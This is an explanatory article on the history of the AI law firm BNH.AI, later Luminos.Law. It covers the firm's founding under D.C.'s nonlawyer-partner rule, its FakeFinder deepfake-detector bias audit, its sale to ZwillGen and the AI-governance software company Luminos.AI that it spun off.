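# Luminos.Law (formerly BNH.AI): the founding, renaming, division and sale of an AI law firm

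## Why did a lawyer and a data scientist found a law firm together in Washington?

BNH.AI was a small law firm in Washington, D.C. that advised companies on the legal risks of artificial intelligence (AI). Andrew Burt, a lawyer, and Patrick Hall, a data scientist, launched it publicly on 19 March 2020. The firm later renamed itself Luminos.Law, and in 2024 it placed its software in a separate company, Luminos.AI. The privacy and technology law firm ZwillGen acquired the law practice in a deal that closed on 31 December 2024.

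Hall was a partner in the firm although he was not a lawyer. In March 2020, the legal profession's ethics rules prohibited this everywhere in the United States except the District of Columbia. Burt gave that exception as the reason for choosing Washington when he announced the firm on the blog of Immuta, the data company where he worked.

### The founders and the launch

Burt had spent much of his career among data scientists. After Yale Law School he became special adviser for policy to the head of the FBI's Cyber Division. He was lead author of the bureau's after-action report on the 2014 data breach at Sony, according to his firm biography, reproduced on the website Practice Source. At the FBI he was often "the only lawyer in a room full of data scientists," he recalled in *Meet LuminosAI*, a profile by M13, a venture capital firm that invested in the later software company. In 2016 he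 joined Immuta, which sells software for governing data, and by 2020 he was its chief legal officer.

Hall had worked on machine learning at the analytics company SAS and then at H2O.ai, an open-source AI software company, where he was senior director of product. He had written a book on interpretability, or making a model's workings understandable to people, and he taught graduate courses in data mining and machine learning at George Washington University. In a LinkedIn post quoted in The Global Legal Post's *Immuta chief legal officer co-launches Washington DC-based AI legal boutique*, Hall wrote that he had seen great progress on opacity and discrimination in machine learning, and that the biggest challenges were now regulation, governance and law. Burt was making the same argument from the legal side.

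Burt told the technology news site VentureBeat that the name was shorthand for "Burt and Hall". He became managing partner and Hall became principal scientist. Both kept their existing jobs, and Immuta incubated the firm, though Burt did not explain in his announcement what that involved. He had planned to launch the firm publicly at the SXSW festival earlier in March, but it opened in the first weeks of the coronavirus pandemic instead.

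The firm already had a handful of customers, according to BigDATAwire's *New Law Firm Tackles AI Liability* (2020), but Burt did not name them. He expected business from both small startups and Fortune 100 companies. He expected healthcare and finance to lead because companies in those sectors were used to strict regulation of their decisions. He left open whether the firm would defend companies in court. He told VentureBeat that customers were coming before any lawsuit, either to find out what could go wrong with a system or to stop something that was already going wrong.

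### The case for combining law and data science

Burt argued that managing the risks of AI required both legal and technical expertise, and that a firm had to combine the two.

In the Fortune article *Why this law firm only works on artificial intelligence*, Vanian (2021) reported the founders' view that a legal problem in a machine-learning system is seldom as simple as a software bug that someone can patch. A lawyer assessing such a system needs to know what data it was trained on, how its behaviour may shift as new data arrive, and how an attacker could tamper with it. Data scientists can answer those questions, but they need legal help with others, such as how to divide a population into groups so that a fairness test matches the fairness rules in force. Some decisions need both professions, such as when to retrain a model, since a system that passed a review in January may behave differently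 by June.

Burt thought lawyers and data scientists were bad at talking to each other. He told Vanian that lawyers were intimidated by the statistics and data scientists by the legal jargon. Hall said lawyers feel they have accomplished something when they sit in a room and talk, while data scientists feel they have wasted their time if nobody wrote code in the meeting. The evidence for this problem is the founders' own experience, and they had a service to sell to both professions. Still, both had worked for years at companies where they would have seen it.

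What clients were supposed to fear was AI liability, meaning a company's exposure to lawsuits, regulatory penalties or other legal claims because of an AI system it builds or uses. Burt sorted it into fairness, privacy and security. Brenda Leong, who had become a partner by 2022, gave a fuller account of each in an interview with the D.C. Bar, Murph (2022), in *BNH.AI Experts Seek to Demystify AI Vulnerabilities & Risks in Upcoming CLE*:

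- Fairness: historical data carry the biases of the people and institutions that produced them, so a model that learns from the data can discriminate in hiring, lending or housing.
- Privacy: a founding principle of the field is to collect no more data than a service needs, whereas machine learning needs data in very large amounts.
- Security: an attacker can damage a machine-learning system without breaking into it, for instance by feeding it false data ("poisoning") or by working out from the outside how the model behaves ("model extraction").

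Burt saw interpretability as a problem common to all of these, because a company that cannot interpret its model will struggle to see which liabilities the model is creating. He also expected liability to grow with a model's usefulness, since automated decisions are valuable because a company can apply them to many people, and a mistake affects just as many. He therefore predicted class actions, most of which he thought would end in settlements.

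Burt agreed that AI called for new laws, but he rejected the idea that lawyers were starting from nothing in 2020. His example was SR 11-7, the Federal Reserve's 2011 guidance to banks on model risk (the risk of relying on quantitative models). VentureBeat thought his insistence on precedent "perhaps somewhat controversial", but the example does show that regulators had dealt with faulty models long before the current wave of AI. However, SR 11-7 was supervisory guidance for banks and placed no duty on hospitals or employers. In 2022 Leong gave a broader answer that was more relevant to most clients. She said that civil rights law on employment, finance and housing already covered decisions made with AI, as did much of what the Federal Trade Commission enforced. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) replaced SR 11-7 in April 2026.

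### Rule 5.4(b), step by step

None of this explains why Hall had to be a partner rather than an employee. Law firms everywhere hire people from other professions, but a firm in New York could not have given a data scientist a share of the business.

In 1928 the American Bar Association (ABA) adopted a ban on sharing legal fees with nonlawyers, after large corporations had begun hiring lawyers and selling their services to customers. In 1983 it adopted Model Rule 5.4, which bars both fee sharing and partnerships with nonlawyers. This history comes from a D.C. Bar committee report attached to the D.C. Court of Appeals' *Notice* (2026). Each jurisdiction may adopt or change the ABA's model rules, but nearly all had followed this one. The rule is meant to protect lawyers' independent judgment, because an owner who owes no professional duty to the client might press the firm's lawyers to put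 profit ahead of the client's interests.

The District departed from the model in 1991. Its version, D.C. Bar's *Rule 5.4*, keeps the general ban on fee sharing in paragraph (a) and makes an exception for organisations that satisfy paragraph (b). The opening words of paragraph (b) already contain two tests. The nonlawyer who holds a financial interest or managerial authority must be an individual, and that individual must perform professional services that help the organisation provide legal services to clients. Four numbered conditions follow:

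1. The organisation's sole purpose is providing legal services to clients.
2. Everyone with managerial authority or a financial interest undertakes to abide by the Rules of Professional Conduct, lawyer or not.
3. The lawyers who hold such authority or interest undertake to be responsible for the nonlawyers as if the nonlawyers were lawyers under their supervision.
4. The organisation sets out these conditions in writing.

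Under the third condition, lawyers are responsible for a nonlawyer partner's misconduct if they knew or reasonably should have known of it, whereas a lawyer supervising an ordinary nonlawyer employee is responsible only for misconduct the lawyer actually knew of. Burt therefore took on more responsibility for Hall as a partner than he would have if Hall had been an employee.

Hall's role fits the text of the rule well. The official comments give examples of the professionals the drafters had in mind, including economists who work with antitrust lawyers and accountants who work with tax lawyers. The list does not mention data scientists, but it is only illustrative, and a data scientist who examines a client's model so that a lawyer can advise on discrimination law does much the same job as the antitrust economist. The text also does not require a nonlawyer partner to work only for the firm,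 so Hall's post at H2O.ai was not in itself an obstacle.

The rule's opening words exclude passive investors, because someone who only supplies money performs no professional services in the firm. They also exclude corporations, which are not individuals. Comment 8 states expressly that the rule does not allow a corporation, investment bank or other investor to take a share of a law firm's income or profits. Immuta could incubate BNH.AI, but the rule gave it no way to own part of the firm in return, and paragraph (c) would have barred it from directing the lawyers' judgment, whatever it paid for.

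The D.C. Bar committee interpreted the sole-purpose condition as barring nonlawyer partners from running separate practices or offering separate non-legal services within the firm. This restriction mattered again once BNH.AI had software.

### Was the District the only place?

Washington was the only place in the country where a lawyer and a nonlawyer could run a law firm together, as Burt told both VentureBeat and BigDATAwire in March 2020. The D.C. Bar's magazine, Washington Lawyer (2020), described the District the same way that May.

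The claim began to fail within five months. The Utah Supreme Court's *Supreme Court Regulatory Reform* (2020) repealed Utah's Rule 5.4 from 14 August 2020. A replacement, Rule 5.4B, let lawyers practise in organisations wholly or partly owned by nonlawyers if the organisation took part in a "regulatory sandbox", a supervised pilot programme. One of the first authorisations resembled Hall's case. An order of 31 August in the court's *Sandbox Authorization Packet* (2020) allowed LawHQ, a Salt Lake City firm, to offer equity to certain software developers as long as nonlawyers owned less than half of the firm. The authorisation initially ran for 24 months and came with reporting duties.

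LawSites' *Arizona Is First State to Eliminate Ban on Nonlawyer Ownership* (2020) noted that Arizona had removed its ban on nonlawyer ownership altogether, while Utah had kept its ban outside the sandbox. The Arizona Supreme Court created a class of licensed firms, called "alternative business structures", in which nonlawyers could hold an economic interest from 1 January 2021.

Leong nevertheless told Murph in December 2022 that the District was the only US jurisdiction to allow nonlawyers "co-equal ownership" of a law firm. This was wrong by then, because Arizona had permitted it for almost two years and Utah allowed full nonlawyer ownership inside its sandbox. It was still true that a firm in the District could take a nonlawyer partner without first obtaining a licence or a court's authorisation. The error does not affect Leong's account of the founding, since no other US jurisdiction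 allowed such ownership when the founders chose Washington.

According to the D.C. Bar committee, the District was the only jurisdiction that allowed partnerships between lawyers and nonlawyers until 1 January 2021. The committee also reports that Utah had allowed them since August 2020. The date depends on whether Utah's pilot programme counts.

Rules on nonlawyer ownership have kept loosening in some places and tightening in others. Arizona had 126 active licensed structures by March 2025. Utah narrowed its sandbox in September 2024 to businesses that serve underserved consumers, after which at least 27 participants left and about a dozen remained. Puerto Rico has let nonlawyers own up to 49% of a law office since January 2026, but it forbids those owners to provide services to the office, whereas the District requires them to. Hall could not have practised there on the terms he had in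 Washington. Tennessee considered nonlawyer ownership and rejected it, as O’Brien (2026) reported in October in *Tennessee decides against non-lawyer investors owning firms*.

The District's own rule may loosen slightly. In April 2026 the D.C. Bar asked the D.C. Court of Appeals to replace "sole purpose" with "principal purpose", so that firms with nonlawyer owners could also sell law-related services. The court took comments until 12 August. The Bar's proposed examples include technology consulting and cybersecurity analysis, which are close to what BNH.AI's technical staff did. Firms with nonlawyer owners would have to register with the Bar and tell clients about those owners. Soysal, Mason and Carroll (2026), who all sit on the committee that drafted the proposal, stressed in *What You Need to Know About Proposed Changes to Rules* that outside investment would remain prohibited.

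### 2019 or 2020?

The firm's founding date is less certain than its launch date. Burt (2026), using the firm's later name, wrote in *Introducing the ZwillGen Automated AI Governance Package* that he founded Luminos.Law in 2019. M13's profile also gives 2019 as the year he left Immuta to start the firm.

The reports from the time do not fit this. On 19 March 2020 BigDATAwire described the firm as having been "up and running for just over a month", which puts its start around mid-February. That month Burt wrote on Immuta's blog, as a current employee, that he and Hall were "just a few weeks in", and The Global Legal Post reported that he would stay on as its chief legal officer. The biography that Practice Source posted with Vanian's August 2021 article still listed both jobs, as did *Andrew Burt*, his contributor page at the legal site Lawfare.

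M13's date for his departure from Immuta is therefore wrong. Burt's own date could be loosely right if he was counting from the first plans with Hall or from a registration that preceded any client work, but he has not said so. According to the accounts closest to the event, the firm began operating in about February 2020.

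## How did the firm grow, and when did it become Luminos.Law?

BNH.AI began with two founders who each had another job. By early 2024, it had hired more lawyers and changed its name to Luminos.Law, and Hall had left. Most of the dates come from staff biographies, which are rarely exact.

### Who joined and who left

Brenda Leong came from the Future of Privacy Forum, a Washington nonprofit that works on data privacy. She had been its senior counsel and director of AI and ethics, and had managed its work on biometrics, particularly facial recognition, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Brenda Leong*. Before that she served in the US Air Force. She was a partner at BNH.AI by 19 December 2022, when Murph interviewed her, but her exact start date is unknown. She and Hall published a column together in the ABA Journal in 2021, but that does not establish where she worked at the time.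 She later became managing partner, according to a later version of *Brenda Leong, AIGP, CIPP/US* from the International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP). Burt still held that title after the firm changed its name, so Leong's promotion came after the renaming.

Jey Kumarasamy joined as an associate. He had studied mathematics and computer science in Toronto and law at McGill, and had worked as a software engineer and a technology lawyer, according to Seton Hall Law School's *Jey Kumarasamy*. His start date is also unknown. The earliest dated record of his AI work is his September 2023 commentary on New York City's law requiring bias audits of hiring software. Cybersecurity Law Report's *ZwillGen Launches AI Division in Washington, D.C* lists the commentary without naming his employer at the time. The firm also had a legal fellow, Ekene Chuks-Okeke, who had practised law in Nigeria,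 according to IAPP's *Ekene Chuks-Okeke, CIPP/E*. None of these sources gives a headcount.

Hall left the firm between December 2022 and November 2023. He was still its principal scientist in December 2022, when he and Leong were about to teach a D.C. Bar course on AI liability. By November 2023, George Washington University's *Media Tip Sheet* described his time at the firm as past. Hall's *Curriculum vitae* lists the BNH.AI post as running from 2019 to 2023. In 2023 he founded a consultancy, HallResearch.ai, and moved from visiting to regular teaching faculty at George Washington University.

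Hall's start date of 2019 matches Burt's later account rather than the launch reports. O'Reilly, the technology publisher, lists an article by Hall and Burt dated 12 December 2019, so they were at least working together by then.

Rule 5.4(b) had allowed Hall, a nonlawyer, to be a partner. In October 2022 he and Burt described BNH.AI as "jointly run by legal and data science personnel". In January 2024, after Hall had left, the firm called itself "uniquely made up of lawyers and data scientists". A firm in any state could fit that description by hiring data scientists as employees. The firm still had data scientists, but none of these sources names another nonlawyer partner.

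### What clients bought

In *Do Deepfakes Discriminate?*, a slide presentation for a Philadelphia Federal Reserve workshop, Hall and Burt (2022) grouped the firm's services under "audit", "address" and "automate". The firm examined models for legal exposure, advised clients and gave them documents showing how they had dealt with a risk, and built custom software for routine checks.

Leong's biographies are more specific, listing AI governance policies, model audits, frameworks for managing model risk, and the design and certification of de-identification. De-identification means altering data so that records no longer identify particular people, and certification confirms that a dataset meets that standard. World Bank's *Brenda Leong*, from the BNH.AI period, and IAPP's *Brenda Leong, AIGP, CIPP/US*, written after the renaming, describe the practice in nearly the same words, but the later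 one adds generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images or other content.

The firm took an early interest in incident response, or planning for what to do when a system fails. Burt and Hall published an article on it in May 2020 and a sample checklist the same year. In 2021 the firm worked with IQT Labs, part of In-Q-Tel, a nonprofit that invests in technology for US intelligence agencies, to collect 169 failures of AI tools that the news media had covered between 1988 and 2021. Brennen and Ashley reported in *AI Assurance*, a series of posts for IQT Labs, that 95% were unintentional, with causes such as poor design, missing tests and users who misread the output. This finding suited the firm, which sold testing before release. But Brennen and Ashley warned that the press covers only a fraction of failures. Successful attacks that nobody noticed would also be missing, so the true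 share of attacks could be higher.

The two organisations also wrote a 90-minute exercise in which players act as an intelligence agency's response team after someone alleges that its deepfake detector is faulty. Players take roles such as data scientist, lawyer and deputy director while a moderator adds complications. *Finding Deepfakes* (Brennan, Sutherlin and colleagues, 2025) describes a session at the National Defense University in September 2023. In the scenario, an invasion of Taiwan seemed imminent, and the group passed on intelligence that relied on the tool and turned out to be wrong.

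By January 2024 the firm was also red teaming generative AI, which means testing a system by trying to make it fail. In ZwillGen's *How to Red Team Generative AI* (2024), a post the firm wrote a year before ZwillGen bought the firm, it said it had tested "some of the highest profile GenAI systems in the world" but named none of them. Lawyers first identified the harms most likely to create liability, which the firm called "degradation objectives", and the testing plan followed from those. Riskier systems got more testing, often by outsiders. The testers recorded their results in a standard form so that the engineers responsible for the model could use them.

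The firm did this work under legal privilege, which generally protects confidential communications between lawyer and client from disclosure in a lawsuit. That gave companies a reason to buy testing from a law firm instead of a technical consultancy, since a written record of a model's faults would be useful to anyone suing over them. But Hall and Burt promised privilege only "to the extent feasible", and it does not normally cover the underlying facts, such as how a model behaves.

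### The FakeFinder audit

The best-documented engagement is an audit of FakeFinder, an open-source tool that combines six models to predict whether a video is a deepfake. IQT Labs, which built the tool, audited it between July and September 2021 using an ethics framework the US intelligence community had published in 2020.

Accounts differ on what BNH.AI contributed. IQT Labs' *Interrogating RoBERTa* mentions only "legal input" from Burt and Hall, and Brennan and colleagues credit IQT with the testing. But in the detailed post on bias, Brennen and Ashley wrote that the founders advised on a legally defensible method and that BNH.AI then ran the bias tests on two of the six models, Selimsef and NTech.

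The same post shows roughly how the legal and technical work fitted together, although it does not attribute each step to Burt or Hall. Discrimination law determined which groups to compare, and case law guided the thresholds for a worrying result. The technical work was then to score each video, sort the scores by group, compare the outcomes and errors, and check whether chance could explain the differences.

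Facebook had released about 5,000 videos for a deepfake detection contest without demographic labels, so before testing, the auditors labelled a subset by hand as East Asian, Black, South Asian or White, and as female or male. These labels recorded how people looked to the auditors, which may not match how those people would describe themselves. Most of the fakes were face swaps, which put one person's face on another person's body, and the auditors found no precedent for deciding whose race or sex should count. They tested Selimsef on both faces and bodies, with similar results, and NTech on faces only.

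The main measure was the adverse impact ratio, which is the rate at which a protected group gets some outcome divided by the rate for a comparison group. If an employer selects 60 of 100 men and 42 of 100 women, the ratio is 0.42 ÷ 0.60, or 0.70, which is below the customary four-fifths guideline of 0.80. BNH.AI accepted ratios from 0.80 to 1.25, since 1.25 is the same gap in the opposite direction. It applied the same range to ratios of accuracy and error rates.

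For FakeFinder, the outcome was a verdict that a video was fake. Hall and Burt published the following ratios for one model. Their false positive figure for East Asian faces matches the one Brennen and Ashley gave for NTech.

| Comparison | Adverse impact ratio | Accuracy ratio | False positive ratio (real video called fake) | False negative ratio (fake missed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| East Asian to White | 1.004 | 1.005 | 6.438 | 0.394 |
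| Black to White | 0.821 | 0.969 | 0.000 | 3.488 |
| South Asian to White | 0.694 | 1.017 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Women to men | 1.035 | 0.988 | undefined (no errors for men) | 2.276 |

Only the South Asian figure misses the four-fifths guideline, and it is probably a false alarm. The model made no errors on South Asian faces in this test, so it flagged every fake and no real videos. The low ratio must therefore mean that fakes made up a smaller share of the South Asian videos than of the White ones. Brennen and Ashley also suspected the data, but their explanation was that there were too few South Asian examples. The adverse impact ratio does not account for whether a verdict was right, so it is an awkward measure for a detector.

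The error rates are more worrying. The model labeled real videos of East Asian faces as fake at 6.4 times the rate for White faces, and it missed fakes with Black faces at 3.5 times the White rate. The other ratios that Hall and Burt published imply false positive rates of about 3% for East Asian faces and 0.5% for White faces, and missed-fake rates of about 7% for Black faces and 2% for White faces. They did not publish how many videos each rate was based on, and with errors this rare, a few videos could account for much of the gap.

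Brennen and Ashley concluded that NTech was more likely to be wrong for protected classes than for White people. The table supports this for Black faces, but overall accuracy was slightly higher for both Asian groups than for White faces. These results appear to come from the model's training data, where the score gaps were small. On separate test data, the model's scores for correctly detected fakes differed by 10.67% between White and Black faces and by 11.08% between men and women. The auditors recommended reducing the bias and testing the other four models.

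### What the four-fifths guideline proves

The guideline comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which federal agencies adopted in 1978. Under it, agencies generally treat a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. *Towards a Standard for Identifying and Managing Bias in Artificial Intelligence* (Schwartz, Vassilev and colleagues, 2022) quotes the text and explains how courts have used such tests. According to an article on JD Supra, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) called the guideline a "rule of thumb" and applied it to hiring algorithms.

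A ratio below 0.80 does not prove illegal discrimination, because an employer can still defend a selection test by showing that it is related to the job and consistent with business necessity. A ratio above 0.80 does not clear the employer, because courts also consider whether chance could explain the difference, and the ratio does not reflect sample size. Selecting 6 of 10 men and 4 of 10 women gives a ratio of 0.67, but such a gap can easily arise by chance. Selecting 600 of 1,000 men and 510 of 1,000 women gives a passing ratio of 0.85, but a gap that large in a sample of that size would very rarely arise by chance. Federal appeals courts disagree on whether a plaintiff must show that a gap is large as well as statistically significant.

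The law set no threshold for deepfake detectors, so BNH.AI borrowed one from employment law. That threshold did not legally apply to FakeFinder, which isn't used for hiring, so a score of 0.694 broke no rule.

The guideline's official standing has weakened since the audit. In June 2026 the Justice Department concluded that the Uniform Guidelines' approach to disparate impact (harm to a protected group from a neutral policy) conflicted with federal employment discrimination law. The Office of Personnel Management then removed references to the guidelines from federal hiring regulations, effective 31 July, according to NT Lakis' *OPM Removes Uniform Guidelines References from Federal Hiring Regulations*. The National Law Review reported that the EEOC planned to rescind parts of the guidelines, with final action projected for November 2026. The law firm Ogletree pointed out that including this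 plan in the agency's agenda did not itself change the law.

### Did Burt co-author the NIST framework?

M13, which invested in the later software company, credits Burt with co-authoring the AI Risk Management Framework. The framework is voluntary guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST's documents support a narrower claim.

The front matter of NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) names no individual authors. According to NIST's web page *AI Risk Management Framework*, more than 240 organisations contributed over 18 months, and the agency is now revising the document. However, the March 2022 report on bias by Schwartz and colleagues, part of a NIST series related to the framework, lists Burt and Hall among its six authors. NIST added the report's section on discrimination law, the firm's specialty, after public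 comments, but does not identify who drafted it.

Hall also moderated a panel at the second workshop on the framework, on 30 March 2022 (NIST, 2022). The panel discussed "Govern", the part of the framework about building a culture of risk management. Both founders therefore contributed to the work surrounding the framework, but "co-authored" is accurate only for the bias report.

### From BNH.AI to Luminos.Law

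When the framework came out, Burt predicted that it could define the standard legal approach to AI risk. AIwire's *NIST Puts AI Risk Management on the Map with New Framework* (2023) reported this on 27 January and called him the founder of BNH.ai. That is the latest known dated use of BNH.ai as the firm's current name.

The first firmly dated use of the new name is the red-teaming post of 4 January 2024, so the firm was renamed between those dates, probably by about August 2023. *Law and Language models*, an undated conference page, lists Burt as managing partner of Luminos.Law beside a photograph filed under that month. This is weak evidence, because the organisers could have changed the text after they added the photograph.

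Later references do little to narrow the range. Brennan and colleagues used the new name for the September 2023 exercise, but they were writing in 2025 and noted that the firm was still BNH.AI when it developed the exercise. TechTarget's *Patrick Hall* describes the firm as "now Luminos.Law" without dating the change. No announcement of the new name has surfaced, and none of these sources includes a reason from the firm.

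## Why did the firm's software become a separate company?

By 2022 the law firm was selling custom software alongside its advice. In April 2024 Burt and a former colleague launched a separate company, Luminos.AI, to develop the software and sell it more widely. Clients needed more review of their AI systems than they could pay lawyers to do, and a law firm could not sell shares to raise the money for a full software product.

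### The cost of reviewing AI by hand

According to M13, which was relaying Burt's account, clients liked the firm's legal work but could not afford all the advice they needed, so the firm built software to do more of that work.

*A Data Scientist and a Lawyer Walk Into… Two Different Bars* (Burt, 2025) uses an invented example to show why legal review of a model takes so long. A data scientist asks a lawyer whether a model is ready to deploy. The lawyer wants a written description, which the data scientist spends a week compiling from colleagues, code repositories and project records. The lawyer spends another week reading it, then asks who reviewed the training data and whether anyone tested the model for bias. After three weeks they learn that nobody did, and the lawyer does not yet know which tests to request. They still have to find or write the testing code, run it and decide what to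 do about any bias.

Burt estimated that the whole process typically took three to six months. He thought companies either skimped on the review or let it delay their products. The estimate is his own, and he was selling a remedy, but his example shows why software might help. Most of those first three weeks are spent finding information and choosing tests. A firm that has done this work often enough can standardise it, though deciding what to do about a biased model is harder to automate.

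Burt told IAPP that the firm created a separate team, rather than keeping its tools for its own lawyers, because the firm was small and law firms cannot accept outside capital. He told Reuters that a widely available product needed a full software development team and outside investors, according to LegalTechTalk's *New AI legal risk company Luminos.AI spins off from DC law firm* (2024), which reprinted the opening of the Reuters report.

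Rule 5.4(b) barred a venture capital fund from owning part of the firm. While Hall was a partner, the rule also required the firm to provide only legal services, which was a second obstacle to selling software. Hall's departure in 2023 may have removed that second obstacle, but a venture capital fund still could not own part of the firm.

Burt's statement about outside capital was a little too broad, because law firms can borrow from banks and Arizona had let nonlawyers invest in licensed firms since 2021. But a separate company was the obvious solution for a Washington firm that wanted venture capital. Larger firms had done the same. According to *AI legal risk company spins off from DC law firm* (Dino, 2024), a summary of the Reuters report, Orrick, Herrington & Sutcliffe spun off a software business called Joinder in 2021, and Keesal, Young & Logan set up KP Labs in 2018.

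### The launch and the founding date

Luminos.AI launched publicly on Monday, 22 April 2024. Its chief executive was Mike Schiller, a co-founder of Immuta, where Burt had also worked. Burt remained managing partner of the law firm. The new company had raised $1.7 million in 2023 in a round led by the venture capital firm Bloomberg Beta, Dino reported, and it expected to close a second round soon. Law360's *DC Boutique's AI Risk Software Is Available On New Platform* described the launch as making the law firm's custom tools easier to get at a lower cost.

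Sources disagree about when Burt and Schiller founded the company. Stanford CodeX's *Luminos*, an entry in the university's legal technology index, gives 2022. The company's press release, LuminosAI's *Luminos.AI Becomes First Vendor Certified* (2026), gives 2023. Either year is compatible with the company raising money in 2023 and launching in 2024. The founders might have registered it in 2022 and started work the next year, but they have not explained the difference. The software is older than the company. Around the time of the launch, Burt told IAPP that the team had developed the products over the previous four years, which means the work began in 2020, when the law firm did.

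### The first products

The company started with six products. IAPP mentioned tools for automating reports, calculating bias, monitoring risk and managing legal privilege. The reporting tool generated compliance documents for AI models, which a company could use if it faced a lawsuit or questions from a regulator. Burt, Schiller and Lorica (2024) argued in *What is an AI Alignment Platform?* that companies had too many separate tools for building and monitoring AI, and none that offered a unified way to keep models in line with the law and company values.

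The bias calculator automated work that the law firm had done by hand in the FakeFinder audit, when the firm used the adverse impact ratio to compare outcomes between groups. Choosing the groups, measures and thresholds is harder than the arithmetic, which a spreadsheet can do, and Burt said the calculator drew on legal precedent for those choices. He called the legal thresholds "the floor" and expected companies to add other tests from current research.

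Someone still has to check whether an automated test suits the system. Otherwise, a calculator would repeat false alarms like the one over South Asian faces in the FakeFinder audit. The thresholds also need updating as the law changes. Burt said the team would watch for legal changes that required updates, and the federal retreat from the four-fifths guideline in 2026 is one.

LuminosAI's guide *AI Governance, AI Evaluations & AI Risk Management*, which the company last reviewed in June 2026, explains the privilege feature more fully. Customers can choose whether to assert attorney-client privilege over a particular test or workflow. The company wrote that it can support this because lawyers built the platform, which is a weak reason because privilege depends on the role of the customer's own lawyer in the test. A court may reject the claim whatever setting the customer chose.

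Judicial AI was still a prototype in 2024, and only a few customers were trying it. It addressed a problem that the bias calculator could not. Hiring software produces a decision that an auditor can count, whereas a chatbot produces text that someone has to read. According to IAPP, Judicial AI worked in three steps:

1. The software drew up a "legal constitution", a written set of standards that a model had to meet.
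2. The developers used the constitution to train a second AI system as a "judge".
3. The judge evaluated the first system's outputs for compliance with the standards.

A judge of this kind can review far more text than a team of lawyers could, but it can misread either the output or the standard. Lawyers could check it by assessing a sample of the same outputs and seeing how often they agree with it. Burt did not give IAPP an error rate for the judge.

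### One funding round or two?

On 10 November 2025 the Washington DC Economic Partnership, a nonprofit that promotes business in the city, reported in *Capital Insights* (WDCEP 2025) that the company had $7.75 million in new funding, but did not name the investors. On 24 February 2026 the company announced that it had closed a round led by M13. Burt (2026), in *The Future of AI Governance Is Here*, named Bloomberg Beta and six other participants but gave no amount.

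These are probably the same funding round. M13 had invested before the November report, since *Join our constellation*, its job board for the companies it backs, already included Luminos.AI on 30 October 2025. M13 also lists a news story about the $7.75 million alongside its profile of the company. Most likely, the company waited to announce the round until it had a product to launch with it. But neither the company nor M13 has confirmed this, so there may have been a second round of undisclosed size.

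If the funding came in one round, the company has disclosed $9.45 million in total. That figure would be too low if the second round Burt expected in 2024 closed separately.

The company was still small when it received the money. M13's job board listed it as having 1 to 10 employees in October 2025, and the November 2026 version, M13's *Luminos*, listed 11 to 50. Its leadership had also changed. Burt was chief executive by February 2026, and Schiller was chief technology officer by June. Selling the law firm to ZwillGen would have given Burt more time for the company, but the date of the leadership change is unknown.

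### Lighthouse

When it announced the funding, the company also launched Lighthouse, which tests generative AI and AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) for legal risk. Like the Judicial AI prototype, it relies on written "constitutions". It looks like that prototype's successor, although Burt did not mention Judicial AI when he announced Lighthouse.

A legal or governance team first builds a constitution for a particular source of risk. LuminosAI (2026) gave the European Union's AI Act, data protection rules and the law on unfair or deceptive practices as examples. Lighthouse then tests the AI system against each provision and produces a "heat map" of the risks and a plain-English document formatted as a legal memo. It can review images, audio and video as well as text. M13 reported that one large customer had built it into its software release process and ran automated reviews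 every day.

Burt wrote that Lighthouse can test for any legal risk that can be expressed as a declarative statement, such as an instruction to do something or not to do it. This is a bigger limitation than it sounds. "Do not disclose one customer's account number to another" is easy to check against a single conversation, but a ban on deceptive practices is harder because someone first has to decide what would deceive a customer in that setting. Discrimination may appear only when someone compares many conversations. An employer's defence that a selection test is job-related depends on facts outside the system.

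Burt said Lighthouse removes the slow step of having technical staff translate a policy document into code. But someone still has to translate the law into provisions, and if a provision is too narrow, a system can pass every test and still break the law.

### Did approvals fall from weeks to minutes?

The company said early customers used Lighthouse to cut the approval time for an AI system from weeks to minutes. It did not name those customers, say how many systems they tested or say what it meant by approval.

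The claim is partly plausible. In Burt's example from 2025, weeks passed before anyone ran a test, and a product with ready-made tests and automatic memos could remove much of that delay. But even if the tests take minutes, a lawyer still has to read the memo and decide whether the company should accept the risks it describes. If approval also takes only minutes, the customer is relying almost entirely on the constitution and the scoring being right.

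No independent test of the claim has surfaced. The company has publicised two forms of outside recognition, but neither measures speed:

- The Ethical Tech Project, a nonprofit, made Luminos.AI the first vendor to pass its certification in May 2026. LuminosAI described the certification as a checklist in seven areas, including risk mapping, documentation and the ability to assess different models.
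- The research firm Gartner included the company in a January 2026 report on well-funded startups in AI risk management. LuminosAI (2026) reproduced Gartner's disclaimer that it does not endorse the vendors in its research.

ZwillGen (2026) repeated the weeks-to-minutes claim in a joint press release with the company but added no evidence for it. ZwillGen also had a financial interest, because one of its affiliates had invested in Luminos.AI.

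### From legal teams to people who do not write code

In early 2026 the company was still describing its platform as built "by lawyers for lawyers". By October it was addressing people who build AI tools without writing code. The change shows in how it described its customers over the year:

| 2026 | Intended users | What the company offered |
|---|---|---|
| February | Legal and AI governance teams | A readable memo on legal risk, without the need to ask technical staff for explanations |
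| May | Legal, data science, security and compliance teams | "Law-firm grade" evaluations of high-risk systems |
| June | Lawyers and engineers | Legal tests that run automatically inside the engineers' software process |
| October and November | Anyone who builds AI, with or without code | Tests without coding or a wait for legal review |

LuminosAI explained its reasoning in *Our Story*, arguing that product managers, marketers and operations staff now build AI features, while existing evaluation tools are for the ten percent who write code. It cited a 2026 figure from Writer, which sells AI software to businesses, that business teams rather than IT departments build 79% of AI apps. That figure supports the general point but not the company's claim that "almost nobody" building AI is an engineer, since it leaves about a fifth of apps to IT departments.

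A user of the new service only has to describe an AI agent and either supply records of its conversations or let the company generate test data. The company then builds and runs the test. According to LuminosAI's *Platform*, the results include examples of each failure, its cause and a ranked list of fixes. The service works with tools for building agents without programming, such as Microsoft's Copilot Studio and Zapier.

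In June the company compared itself with OneTrust and Credo AI, which sell governance software to legal and compliance departments. By November it was comparing itself with developers' testing tools such as LangSmith and Promptfoo. Its main criticism of these tools was that they leave users to work out what to test for. This part of the company's business, deciding what to test for, still resembles the law firm's red teaming, which began with lawyers identifying the harms most likely to create liability.

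It is less clear how the company scores an agent's answers, because it did not explain what does the grading in its new service. In *Our Story* it said that asking one AI to grade another "doesn't work". This seems inconsistent with Judicial AI, which used one AI system to judge another, though the company may mean only that a grader needs carefully written standards.

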